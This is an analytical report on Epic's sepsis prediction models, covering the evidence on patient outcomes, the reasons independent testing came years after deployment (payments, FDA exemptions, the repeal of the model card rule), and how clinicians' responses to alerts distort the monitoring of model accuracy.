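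Patients received antibiotics a median of 42 minutes sooner. The difference was 54 minutes among patients whose score had reached the threshold first, which is closer to the "almost an hour" that Epic's Emily Barey described. Roughly 70% of patients in each group received antibiotics, so doctors did not achieve this by giving them to everyone. The researchers also found no increase in *C. difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can cause.

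Part of the gain can't have come from better prediction. The median time from a doctor's order to the first dose fell from 0.7 to 0.4 hours. That interval starts after the doctor has decided to treat, so the improvement there came from the pharmacist rather than the model.

The benefit may be smaller than it looks. Tarabichi wrote in AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes* that after five months it seemed unethical to keep withholding the alerts, and Siwicki quotes Barey saying that the trial ended early. Trials that stop when the results look good tend to exaggerate the effect, because they are more likely to stop when chance has inflated the results. Earlier antibiotics also explain little of the increase in days alive and out of hospital. The correlation between antibiotic timing and that measure was −0.18, so timing accounts for about 3% of the variation.

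Tarabichi argues in AJMC that validation studies test a model "in a vacuum" and miss how it helps a team. He is right that a study like Michigan's cannot measure benefit. But his own trial doesn't isolate the model's contribution, because a pharmacist responding to a simple checklist might have achieved the same result.

### Other studies of deaths

A much larger randomized trial supports that possibility. In *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (2024), Yaseen Arabi and colleagues tested alerts based on qSOFA, which uses three bedside signs and no machine learning, and which did about as well as version 1 in North Carolina. They switched the alerts on in random order across 45 wards of five Saudi hospitals, with about 60,000 patients. After statistical adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alerts. The trial ran through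 the first waves of COVID-19, so the result depends on how well the adjustment handled changes over time. Still, it is the best evidence that sepsis alerts can save lives.

The outcome studies of more sophisticated models have weaker designs. Wong and colleagues describe TREWS, COMPOSER and Duke's Sepsis Watch as generally more accurate than version 2. Studies of TREWS and COMPOSER have also measured deaths, but neither main study was randomized.

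Johns Hopkins University researchers developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). In a 2022 study at five hospitals, Roy Adams and colleagues examined 6,877 septic patients for whom TREWS had raised an alert before they received antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower than when nobody did, after adjustment for how ill the patients were. Because every patient had an alert, the comparison measures the value of a prompt response. It may overstate that value, since clinicians probably confirm the clearest cases fastest, and patients with confusing illnesses may do worse for reasons the records don't capture.

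COMPOSER runs at the University of California San Diego and analyzes more than 150 variables per patient. Ya Libnan's *When every minute matters* (2026) reports that its use was associated with a 17% relative reduction in hospital deaths in a study of more than 6,200 septic patients. The researchers compared the months before and after they introduced it.

At Prisma Health in South Carolina, a before-and-after study of version 1 produced an even bigger figure. Dutta and colleagues report that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after the alerts began, and they warn of a high potential for bias. (Press reports in 2021 had given the reduction as 4%. Both could be right if the 4% meant percentage points. A fall from 10% to 6%, for example, lowers the odds by 43%.)

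A before-and-after study can show sepsis mortality falling even when no additional patients survive, because staff who are more watchful for sepsis may also diagnose milder cases. Suppose a hospital records 100 septic patients in one year and 10 of them die. It then introduces alerts. The next year it has 100 similar patients, of whom 10 die, but staff also diagnose sepsis in 50 milder cases that they would once have called pneumonia or a urinary infection. If one of those 50 dies, mortality falls from 10% to 7.3%, although the alerts have not prevented any deaths. The Prisma researchers identified sepsis from billing codes, which makes this kind of shift hard to rule out.

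The same caution applies to ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert*, which reports a 14% relative reduction in hospital deaths among patients flagged by an alert in London hospitals but describes no randomized comparison. It applies even more to the 20.6% drop in sepsis deaths that Barey cited from Epic's customers, because she gave no details of how they had measured it.

Some recent announcements include accuracy figures but no patient outcomes. Cleveland Clinic tried an AI sepsis system from the company Bayesian Health on more than 3,330 patients at one hospital in 2024 and early 2025. Compared with the hospital's older tools, the system raised a tenth as many false alerts, identified 46% more cases and raised seven times as many alerts before antibiotics, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cleveland Clinic to expand AI sepsis detection*. These would be large improvements in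 accuracy, but the figures come from the hospital's own news release.

In the Stanford study of Epic's index for general deterioration, patients whose score just reached the alert threshold were about 10 percentage points less likely to need an emergency team, move to intensive care or suffer a cardiac arrest than patients whose score fell just below it. The estimate was imprecise, with a range of about 1 to 20 points. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarizes a newer study by Nahass and colleagues in which the software called the hospital's rapid response team automatically. Calls to the team increased and deaths among inpatients fell, though this association doesn't establish that the calls caused the decline.

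### Why accuracy and benefit come apart

An alert helps only if it identifies a patient who needs treatment, arrives before treatment starts and leads someone to act. An invented example shows how much the last two conditions matter. Two hospitals each have 100 septic patients.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Septic patients flagged | 80 | 50 |
| Of those, not yet under treatment | 10 | 30 |
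| Share of those alerts that staff act on | 50% | 90% |
| Patients treated sooner | 5 | 27 |

Hospital A's model is more sensitive than Hospital B's, which misses half the cases. But most of Hospital A's alerts repeat what the doctors already know, and staff have learned to ignore them. Hospital B's model speeds up treatment for five times as many patients as Hospital A's.

False alarms affect the third row of the table. Each one takes a few minutes to check, and after enough of them staff stop looking at the alerts, so a PPV of 13% may be tolerable in one hospital and useless in another. At MetroHealth, the silent run had predicted fewer than 12 alerts a day, and a pharmacist could check each one without interrupting a doctor. Alerts with the same PPV would do more harm as pop-ups that every nurse on a ward had to close.

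How an alert reaches staff can matter more than how the software calculates it. Westphal, Pereira and colleagues (2018), in *An electronic warning system helps reduce the time to diagnosis of sepsis*, followed 637 septic patients at a Brazilian hospital over ten years as it changed its warning system. At first, the median time from triage to diagnosis was more than 19 hours. It fell to about 13 hours when staff looked for cases by hand, and to just over two hours once the software sent alerts to the hospital's telephone service. Other changes at the hospital over those ten years may have contributed, but a drop from 13 hours to two is hard to explain by gradual improvement alone.

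*The Ramathibodi early warning score as a sepsis screening tool* (Suttapanit, Dangprasert and colleagues, 2022) compared 476 emergency patients from before and after a Bangkok hospital's emergency department changed how it screened for sepsis. Patients did not get antibiotics any sooner with the new score.

Version 2's accuracy results justify some optimism, but they don't show what a hospital gains by installing the model. Wong and colleagues say their study was not designed to measure the effect on deaths. Hospitals could find out fairly cheaply by using MetroHealth's method, because the software can show or hide an alert according to a digit in the patient's ID number. Adding a third group, in which qSOFA instead of Epic's model triggers the message to the pharmacist, would also show whether the better model is worth having.

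## Why did independent testing come years after deployment?

Independent testing came late mainly because nobody had to do it before a hospital started using a model. Epic left testing to its customers, and federal regulators did not intervene. Epic's model was also free and already part of the record system, so hospitals could adopt it much faster than researchers could study it.

### The timeline

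| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2016 | Congress exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device |
| 2017 | Epic starts paying hospitals that adopt its newer features; five Colorado hospitals run the sepsis model |
| 2018 | Epic releases version 1 |
| 2019 | Colorado researchers, one of them from Epic, publish a comparison with an older score |
| June 2021 | Michigan researchers publish the first large independent test of version 1 |
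| September 2022 | The FDA takes the position that software for time-critical decisions is a medical device |
| November 2022 | Epic releases version 2 |
| April 2024 | The FDA authorizes its first AI sepsis tool, from another company |
| January 2025 | Record vendors must now describe their predictive models to users |
| August 2025 | 95 organizations use version 2, and more than 100 still use version 1 |
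| February 2026 | Wong and colleagues publish the first multicenter external validation of version 2 |
| October 2026 | The government finalizes a rule that ends the duty to describe models |

Version 2 waited three years and three months for its multicenter test, about as long as version 1 had waited for the Michigan study. By then everyone involved knew how far a vendor's figures could be from a hospital's own, so ignorance of the problem can't explain the second delay. (Currey and Tarabichi's smaller test at a single hospital came out in 2025.)

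Epic disputes the Michigan researchers' statement, quoted in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*, that nobody had published an independent validation before theirs. Epic complained to Pew that the researchers had failed to acknowledge two published studies. One was probably the Colorado comparison, which had an Epic employee among its authors. If so, Epic is right that earlier work had been published, but the researchers could reasonably not count it as independent.

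The adoption counts come from Epic. Dutta and colleagues report that 125 health care organizations were using version 1 in May 2025 and 78 were using version 2. Wong and colleagues report that by August, 95 organizations with a total of 731 hospitals were using version 2. More than 100 organizations were still using version 1, four years after the Michigan study. The number of hospitals in the version 1 organizations isn't public.

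Hospitals that kept the older model probably did so partly because version 2 has to be trained on each hospital's own records, which makes it more work to install. Until 2026, they also had no multicenter evidence that version 2 was better.

Some of the delay comes from research itself.

| Study | Data collected | Published | Time from last patient to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, version 1 | December 2018 to October 2019 | June 2021 | 20 months |
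| Mass General Brigham, version 2 | March to August 2024 | April 2026 | 19 months |
| Four health systems, version 2 | August 2023 to March 2025 | February 2026 | 12 months |

A large health system can collect enough data to learn within a few months how a model performs on its own patients. Emory's six hospitals, for example, supplied 54,420 encounters in two months, 1,880 of them with sepsis. Other hospitals have to wait another year or two for the results, which may never be published.

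### Secrecy and the reluctance to publish

The Michigan researchers blamed part of the problem on "an underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents", as quoted in ACSH's *A.I. Systems Diagnosing Sepsis*. Epic answered the charge of secrecy by telling Pew that more than 2,300 hospitals and 48,000 clinics could see its models and the supporting documentation. Dutta and colleagues likewise say that Epic makes full details of version 2's development available to customers. This access helps hospitals that already use Epic's software, but not outside researchers or hospitals still comparing vendors.

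Trade secrecy kept out researchers who had no access to a hospital using the model, but it did not prevent all independent testing. The Michigan team tested the model's accuracy with only its scores and their own hospital's records. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI & Transparency*, a teaching case from the University of Texas, therefore overstates the effect of secrecy when it claims that independent researchers could not test the model's accuracy.

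Hospitals' ties to Epic may have discouraged their researchers from publishing. In July 2021, a month after the Michigan study, the health news site STAT published an investigation of Epic's algorithms. The Verge's summary, reposted as Gulf News Blog's *Health record company pays hospitals* (2021), reports that researchers at Epic's customers cannot disclose proprietary information and may worry that publishing bad results will complicate their employer's relationship with the company. That worry is understandable, because a hospital depends on its record system for everything from prescriptions to billing and cannot easily replace it.

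Nobody has counted the studies that hospitals shelved for this reason. But employees at several major health systems told STAT that the sepsis model routinely failed to identify the condition in advance and often set off false alarms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. Some of them may have become more critical after reading the Michigan study, but their accounts suggest that several hospitals had noticed the problem without publishing anything about it.

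No one required hospitals to report how the model performed, either. Pew noted in its article on the Michigan study that there was no formal system for monitoring the model's safety across hospitals, and no central reporting when faulty AI led to poor care. If one hospital found the alerts useless and turned them off, another could start using the same model without ever hearing about it.

### Payments

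STAT also reported that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million through a program called the Honor Roll, which it launched in 2017. According to Becker's Hospital Review, hospitals that started using Epic's predictive algorithms and made other technical upgrades could receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, told STAT that Epic boasted about how many hospitals had adopted its algorithms, but he said the number means less if Epic is paying them to do so. He added that Epic had not published the criteria for the awards or how it calculated them.

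Epic replied that the program was voluntary and that the sepsis model was free. Hospitals in the program had to implement a model for predicting sepsis, but Epic said that one from another vendor, or one they had built themselves, would also qualify. If so, Ethics Unwrapped is misleading when it says that Epic paid hospitals up to $1 million each to adopt its sepsis model. The payments were for a package of upgrades, and Epic's sepsis model was one way to meet one of the requirements. It was probably the easiest way, since it was free and already in the software.

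The payments help explain why so many hospitals adopted a sepsis model, but they don't directly explain why so few published a test. Epic told Becker's that the rule required hospitals to implement a model, and did not mention any requirement to test it. Cohen thought the money would matter most to the least sophisticated hospitals, which lack large data teams. If he is right, the payments had the most influence on the hospitals that were least able to test the models they adopted.

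The grants continue. Becker's Hospital Review's *64 health systems make Epic's 2025 Honor Roll* lists grants of $748,000 for NYC Health + Hospitals, New York City's public hospital system, and $261,000 for TidalHealth in Maryland. Temple Health in Philadelphia received $418,000 in 2026. The published criteria cover broad areas such as ease of use, data and analytics, and patient experience, so it isn't clear how much of the money now depends on using predictive models.

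### A model that was already there

When a hospital buys a model from an outside company, it usually has to negotiate a contract, connect the model to its records and justify the expense. At each step, someone may ask for evidence that the model works. A hospital can skip most of these steps if the model is free and already part of its record system.

National surveys fit this explanation. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that hospitals using Epic's record system in 2025 were 21 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI than hospitals with other vendors. This figure is adjusted for hospitals' size, ownership, finances and membership of a larger system, so the gap isn't simply due to Epic having richer customers. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 74% had models from their record vendor.

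In a passage quoted by Healthcare Innovation, the Michigan researchers blamed "ease of integration" and "loose federal regulations" for the model's spread to hundreds of hospitals. Michael Pencina, who directs Duke University's AI health program, partly blamed the hospitals. Duke AI Health quotes him telling STAT that "our naiveté has enabled this kind of behavior" and saying that hospitals should stop accepting tools just because a vendor can deliver them easily. Duke developed a rival sepsis model, so Pencina is not a neutral observer, but he criticizes hospitals like his own as much as Epic.

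### The cost of a test and Epic's advice

Epic argues, as it did in its objections to the Michigan study, that hospitals should test and tune the model before they use it. The company told Tech Brew in 2021 that this work was "required". The advice is sound, but by Epic's account the model's safety then depended on work by hundreds of separate hospitals, many of which had neither the staff nor the money for it.

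A local test requires someone to extract months of scores and patient records, write code that applies a definition of sepsis, and decide which scores to count. Doctors also need to read some patients' charts to check the code's labels. This chart review need not be expensive. Dutta and colleagues studied 198,494 encounters and confirmed their definitions by reviewing 35 randomly chosen records. Having doctors review every possible case would give better labels, but few hospitals could afford it. For most hospitals, the harder part is probably finding analysts who can extract the data, write the code, and choose the scores.

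Some hospitals told STAT that patients benefited after staff refined the model, but that refining it took at least a year, according to KFF Health News' *Costs Mount for Providers Seeking Health Workers in Short Supply*. Pew estimates that fine-tuning an AI program can take years.

A hospital that tests a model independently pays for all of the work, while much of the benefit goes to other hospitals. Suppose 300 hospitals use the same model and a good study costs $200,000 (both figures are invented). If one hospital pays for the study and publishes it, the other 299 learn something for free, so each has a reason to wait for another to go first. Epic could have avoided this problem by paying for independent tests or by making Honor Roll grants conditional on a local test. Either would have been cheap compared with 300 separate studies, though hospitals would still have needed local checks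 because version 1's accuracy varied so much between them.

A model is also harder to test once it has been deployed. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run versions 1 and 2 silently side by side, but the four health systems already depended on sepsis alerts and could not turn them off. Mass General Brigham avoided this problem by running version 2 silently before deciding whether to use it.

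Version 2 may make local testing more common. To train it, a hospital has to assemble its past records and label the patients who had sepsis. Testing requires much of the same preparation, so the hospital can hold back the most recent months of data and check the model on them with little extra work.

### How many hospitals test their models?

The best-known figures come from a January 2025 study in *Health Affairs* by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues, who used a 2023 American Hospital Association survey of 2,425 hospitals. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports that 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% tested them for accuracy and 44% for bias. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that these tests used the hospitals'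 own data.

Of the hospitals with models, 92% used them to predict what would happen to inpatients, the category that includes sepsis alerts. About a quarter got all their models from their record vendor. Testing was more common at hospitals that built their own models, had higher profit margins or belonged to a larger system. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists the reasons Nong's team suggested other hospitals might skip testing: cost, a lack of technical skill or financial incentive, underestimating the possible harm, and a belief that nobody requires it.

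Federal figures from the same survey suggest that fewer than 39% of hospitals with predictive models never check the models' accuracy. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) separated hospitals that tested all or most of their models from those that tested only a few, and repeated the analysis for 2024.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals using predictive AI within their record system | 66% | 71% |
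| Of those, tested at least a few models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested at least a few models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |

Nong's 61% and 44% are close to the 2023 figures for hospitals that tested all or most of their models, so they probably measure the same thing. In 2024, another 15% of hospitals did not know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, which leaves about 3% that said they had tested none. ONC also found that 79% of hospitals evaluated or monitored models after deployment.

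These answers are hard to reconcile with the published record. Of the 1,587 hospitals with predictive AI in the 2024 figures, about 1,300 reported testing at least a few models for accuracy. Yet when Patel and colleagues searched for external validations of any Epic model published up to August 2025, they found studies covering only 34 sites. Hospitals probably do a great deal of testing that they never publish, and many of their tests are probably much less thorough than a published study. The survey lets hospitals decide what counts as an evaluation, so some might include a quick comparison of last month's alerts with last month's billing codes. Only about half the hospitals responded, and the person answering is often the head of information technology, who has some reason to give a reassuring answer.

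Nong's team found less local testing at hospitals that relied on their record vendor's models, while ONC found more at hospitals that used the record system of the leading vendor, Epic. Both findings can be true, because many large health systems use Epic's record system but also build their own models, and their analysts can test Epic's models as well as their own.

Small hospitals are the least likely to test predictive models, but they are also less likely to use them. In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 86% of hospitals in larger systems.

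In the newest survey data, from 2025, Richwine and colleagues found that 69% of 2,203 hospitals used predictive AI and that 70% used AI to predict inpatients' risks. The 69% includes models outside the record system, while 57% used models within it, compared with 71% in 2024. Some of that drop may come from a change in method, because the 2025 study counted hospitals that answered "don't know" as non-users, while ONC had left them out. The 2025 study covers which tools hospitals use and who made them, but not whether anyone tested them, so the 2024 figures on testing are still the latest.

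### The decision-support exemption

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally must review a new blood test for sepsis before a company can sell it. Epic's model did not need this review, according to Pew, because of a law that Congress passed two years before version 1's release.

Section 3060(a) of the 21st Century Cures Act, enacted on December 13, 2016, removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Software has to meet four conditions to qualify:

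1. It does not analyze medical images or signals, such as a CT scan or a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's records.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

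A sepsis score calculated from ordinary chart data seems to meet the first two conditions, but it is more doubtful that it meets the fourth. A doctor who sees a score of 6 can look at the patient's heart rate and laboratory results, but cannot tell from those how a proprietary formula produced the score.

For almost six years, companies had no final guidance on how the FDA would apply the conditions to products like this. The agency issued it on September 28, 2022, according to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*. The FDA's position was that software for time-critical decisions could not meet the third condition, which would make a sepsis alert a medical device.

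The FDA replaced this guidance on January 6, 2026, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The new version moves the point about time-critical decisions from the third condition to the fourth, because a clinician who has to act quickly may be unable to review the basis for a recommendation. The change matters little in practice. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the agency's overall approach to such software has not changed. CITI Program, which trains research staff, includes sepsis alerts among the time-critical alarms that the FDA still treats as devices.

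The FDA has still not defined "time-critical", as Covington points out. Antibiotics for septic shock are clearly urgent, but a vendor could argue that a score meant to put patients on a watch list for the day is not time-critical. The guidance is also non-binding, as Katten notes, so it describes how the FDA reads the law but creates no new legal duty.

Epic released version 2 about six weeks after the 2022 guidance came out, and 731 hospitals were running it within three years. Wong and colleagues describe the model's development and use without mentioning any FDA clearance. Whatever the guidance implies for such a model, it did not lead to an independent test before the model spread.

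Other companies have obtained FDA clearance. Ethics Unwrapped dates the agency's first clearance of an AI tool for detecting sepsis, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, to 2024. Bayesian Health, whose system grew out of work at Johns Hopkins, announced its clearance in 2026, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*. Cleveland Clinic had already used Bayesian's system on patients in 2024, so the hospital did not wait for FDA clearance in that case either.

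Earlier FDA review might have exposed version 1's problems sooner, because the agency would probably have asked about the model's use of antibiotic orders as an input and billing codes as a label. Local testing would still have been necessary, because accuracy varies so much between hospitals.

### The transparency rule and its repeal

The federal government could also influence these models less directly, through ONC's certification of electronic record software. Hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programs. ONC used that power in a rule known as HTI-1, which required vendors to disclose more about their predictive models. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) gives the vendors' deadline as December 31, 2024.

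From January 2025, a vendor that supplied a predictive tool with certified software had to give users 31 pieces of information about it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The information included who had built and paid for the tool, which patients it was meant for, what data it was trained on, how the developer had validated it and how well it performed. The vendor also had to manage the tool's risks. The California Attorney General (2026) compared this "model card" to a nutrition label in a letter to the agency.

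The rule required vendors to describe their testing, but it did not require anyone to test a model independently. The information went to users of the software, not to the public. Wong and colleagues had to cite a Microsoft Teams meeting for Epic's own results on version 2. That meeting took place on February 25, 2025, eight weeks after the disclosure deadline. Hospitals could now find out more before switching a model on, but researchers apparently still had no public document to cite.

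The government has since decided to drop the model card requirement. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, ONC proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and to "fully remove" the model card. It argued that the criteria it wanted to cut or revise were already standard in the market, duplicated other rules or hindered innovation. The final rule, HTI-5, came out on October 26, 2026. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that the agency significantly scaled back its plans. The rule removed only 14 criteria, but it still eliminated the model card, as *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) confirms.

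The repeal has not yet taken effect. ONC's official text, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), sets the start date at 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, with a few provisions following on January 1, 2027. Publication was due on October 28, which puts the start date at December 27, 2026. As of early December, vendors are still formally required to provide the information for a few more weeks. After that, hospitals can still demand the same details in contract negotiations. A large health system may well get them, but a small hospital has less bargaining power.

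### Voluntary guidance

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published guidance on the responsible use of AI in health care. They advise hospitals to assess a tool's risks and biases, monitor its performance once it is in use, and report safety problems confidentially so that other hospitals can learn from them.

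Confidential reporting could help with the problem Pew described, in which hospitals never hear about each other's bad experiences. But all of this is voluntary, and hospitals can ignore it without losing accreditation. Hospitals take accreditation seriously, so a standard that required a local test before any sepsis model went live would have much more effect.

Hospitals without analysts would struggle to meet such a standard. Richwine and colleagues point to two possible sources of help. The Health AI Partnership, a collaboration that advises health care organizations on adopting AI, runs a support network, and the federal Rural Health Transformation Program might pay for rural hospitals to build their own expertise.

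## Why is a model hard to monitor once clinicians act on it?

When staff act on a model's alerts, they change the records the hospital uses to judge the model. If a nurse acts on a warning and the patient stays well, the record shows a warning with nothing after it, just as it would for a false alarm. A false sepsis alert can also look correct, because the alert may prompt the orders that make a patient count as septic. Statisticians have only partly solved this problem for hospitals that follow the voluntary guidance and monitor their models.

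### Alerts that prevent what they predict

Suppose a hospital runs a deterioration model on 10,000 patients without showing staff its alerts, and the model flags 1,000 of them. Of the flagged patients, 300 deteriorate, and so do 100 of the other 9,000. The hospital then turns the alerts on for another 10,000 similar patients. Staff respond to the alerts and prevent 90 of the 300 deteriorations expected among flagged patients.

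| | Alerts hidden | Alerts live |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 300 | 210 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 100 | 100 |
| PPV | 30% | 21% |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 68% |
| Specificity | 92.7% | 91.8% |
| Negative predictive value | 98.9% | 98.9% |

Three of the four measures have fallen, even though the model is as good as before and 90 patients have avoided an emergency. Negative predictive value stays the same because it depends only on unflagged patients, whose care the alerts did not affect.

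The alerts here lower the flagged patients' risk by nine percentage points, a realistic effect given the Stanford estimate of 10 points for Epic's Deterioration Index.

When clinicians prevent the events a model predicts, the model appears less accurate. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, took a published model with an AUROC of 0.86 and edited its patient records to simulate doctors treating the patients it flagged. As they raised the share of flagged patients who were treated and the share of treatments that worked, the AUROC fell as low as 0.24. A value below 0.5 normally means that a model ranks patients backward, but here it meant that treatment had removed most of the events among high-scoring patients and left those among low-scoring ones. No real hospital would prevent nearly every event it was warned about, but even a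 much smaller drop could lead one to retrain or abandon a model that was working.

The same three researchers had already presented this simulation in a 2025 *NEJM AI* paper with Karandeep Singh on the challenges of monitoring prediction models after deployment. Wong and colleagues cite that paper when they write that changes in clinicians' behavior are a widely recognized problem with no standard solution. *TRIPOD+AI*, a reporting guideline for prediction models, does not require researchers to discuss how a model's predictions and the resulting treatment might affect its later performance, according to *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*.

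### Adding back the prevented events

Ansari and colleagues propose a correction:

true PPV = observed PPV − (model's effect on the event rate / alert rate)

In the example, the alerts prevented 90 events among 10,000 patients, so the model's effect on the event rate is −0.009. The alert rate is 0.1. The true PPV is therefore 0.21 + 0.009/0.1 = 0.30, the figure from the silent run. A similar formula restores the sensitivity:

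true sensitivity = 1 − (unflagged events as a share of all patients) / (observed event rate − model's effect)

This gives 1 − 0.010/(0.031 + 0.009), or 75%.

Nobody can count the 90 prevented events directly, because they didn't happen. A hospital could estimate the number by comparing its event rates before and after the alerts went live, here 4.0% and 3.1%. But that attributes the whole difference to the alerts, and in most hospitals the patients, treatments and staff will have changed too.

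The researchers' alternative is to estimate how much the treatment lowers a patient's risk and multiply that by the increase in the share of patients treated. Suppose treatment lowers the risk by 30 percentage points, and doctors treated 4% of patients before the alerts and 7% afterward. The average risk across all patients would then fall by 0.03 × 0.30 = 0.009, or 0.9 percentage points.

That estimate is only as accurate as the 30-point figure for the treatment's benefit. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, who may do worse than untreated patients even if the treatment works. To estimate the benefit, the hospital has to adjust for everything that affects both the decision to treat and the outcome, and it can't check whether it has succeeded. If it put the benefit at 20 points instead of 30, the corrected PPV would be 27%.

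The method also assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts. If a nurse takes a low score as reassurance and checks on a patient less often, the model has changed the care of an unflagged patient, and even the negative predictive value is no longer reliable. The correction also works only for a single prediction per patient or visit, which matters more for the models in this history because Epic's software produces a new score every 15 minutes.

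The evidence for the correction comes entirely from simulation. The researchers generated a million patients and 100 clinicians and tested four scenarios, including one in which a new laboratory test also led doctors to treat more people. When the share of patients receiving treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected PPV was off by about 65% of its true value, while the corrected PPV stayed close to the true value. The algebra worked well in simulation, but the hard part in a real hospital would be estimating the benefit of treatment from messy records.

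### Alerts that create their own confirmation

For sepsis, the bias can also make a model look better than it is, because an alert can prompt clinicians to order the culture and antibiotics that count as evidence of infection under Sepsis-3.

Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients, and 300 of them have the rise in organ failure that Sepsis-3 requires, some from infections and others from causes such as heart failure or dehydration. With the alerts hidden, doctors order cultures and antibiotics for 110 of the 300, so the PPV is 11%. With the alerts live, doctors order both for another 60 as a precaution. All 60 now meet the definition, and the PPV rises to 17%. If the model misses 50 septic patients in each period, its sensitivity also rises, from 69% to 77%.

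Some of the 60 may really have had infections that doctors would have overlooked, which is what the alerts are for. Others may have received antibiotics for nothing. The automated label is the same in both cases. (Label leakage runs in the other direction, with the doctor's order raising the score.)

*Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* gives an idea of how many sepsis labels alerts could create. The model was run on past records, so no one saw its alerts, and it flagged 3,532 hospital stays. Within 48 hours of the first alert, staff had taken sepsis-related cultures in 24% of these stays and given antimicrobials in 13%. In the other 76%, where no culture was taken, a live alert could have prompted one. Only patients with failing organs could then have counted as new cases under Sepsis-3.

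Wong and colleagues found no jump in the sepsis rate for version 2, but their check would not reveal a change in timing. Suppose a patient's organs are already failing at noon, and her doctor would have ordered a culture at 5 p.m., but an alert at noon prompts the order at 12:10. The patient counts as septic either way, so the sepsis rate does not change. But if onset is not recorded until the culture is ordered, the alert's lead time shrinks from five hours to ten minutes, and the alert would look nearly useless even though it sped up her care.

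Alerts also affect which cases a hospital finds. Statisticians call this verification bias, and it has been a problem in studies of diagnostic tests since at least the 1980s. If doctors perform biopsies mainly on patients with a positive test, they rarely discover the cancers the test missed. In the same way, staff who order cultures mainly for flagged patients will find fewer of the septic patients the model missed, so the model's sensitivity will look too high.

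Deterioration models have a similar weakness. Epic's index predicts events that include emergency-team calls and moves to intensive care, both of which staff decide on. If a doctor moves a patient because of a high score, the move counts as a correct prediction even if the patient would have been fine on the ward. A high score is much less likely to cause a death, so tracking deaths separately is a useful check, though a hospital will see far fewer of them.

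A prediction can also cause the death it predicts. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, give the example of a patient who receives comfort care instead of curative treatment and dies as a result. If a model's prediction of death led to that choice, the prediction would be counted as correct. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, conclude that hospitals should judge such models by their effect on decisions and patients as well as by their accuracy. Sepsis alerts are less dangerous in this respect because they usually lead to more treatment.

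Retraining on these distorted records can also make the next model worse, because the records come from a period when alerts were live. If treatment kept many high-risk patients well, the new version may rate similar patients as low risk. If alerts led to extra sepsis labels, it may keep flagging the same kind of patient. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation using data from 130,000 critical care admissions, in which models that predicted death or kidney injury worsened their own later performance and that of other models.

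### Drift

A model's accuracy can also change for reasons unrelated to its alerts, such as when the patient population changes, doctors adopt new habits or hospitals record data differently. This is usually called drift.

*AI Gone Astray* (Yang, Karstens and colleagues, 2022), a project with the news site STAT, measured how sepsis models' performance changed over time in a Boston hospital's intensive care units. The researchers could not get Epic's model, so they built two of their own from Epic's published list of inputs. One was a logistic regression, the type of model Epic used for version 1. The other was a recurrent neural network, which processes a patient's hourly data in sequence. They trained both models on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on later patients without retraining.

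| AUROC by period | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, Epic's inputs | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Same, without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Logistic regression, Epic's inputs | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Same, without diagnosis codes | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
| Neural network, vital signs and age only | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |

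The neural network became barely better than guessing after the hospital switched its diagnosis codes from ICD-9 to the newer ICD-10 in October 2015. It had learned to identify conditions such as diabetes and heart failure from the old codes and could not use the new ones. Without any diagnosis codes among its inputs, the network kept most of its accuracy.

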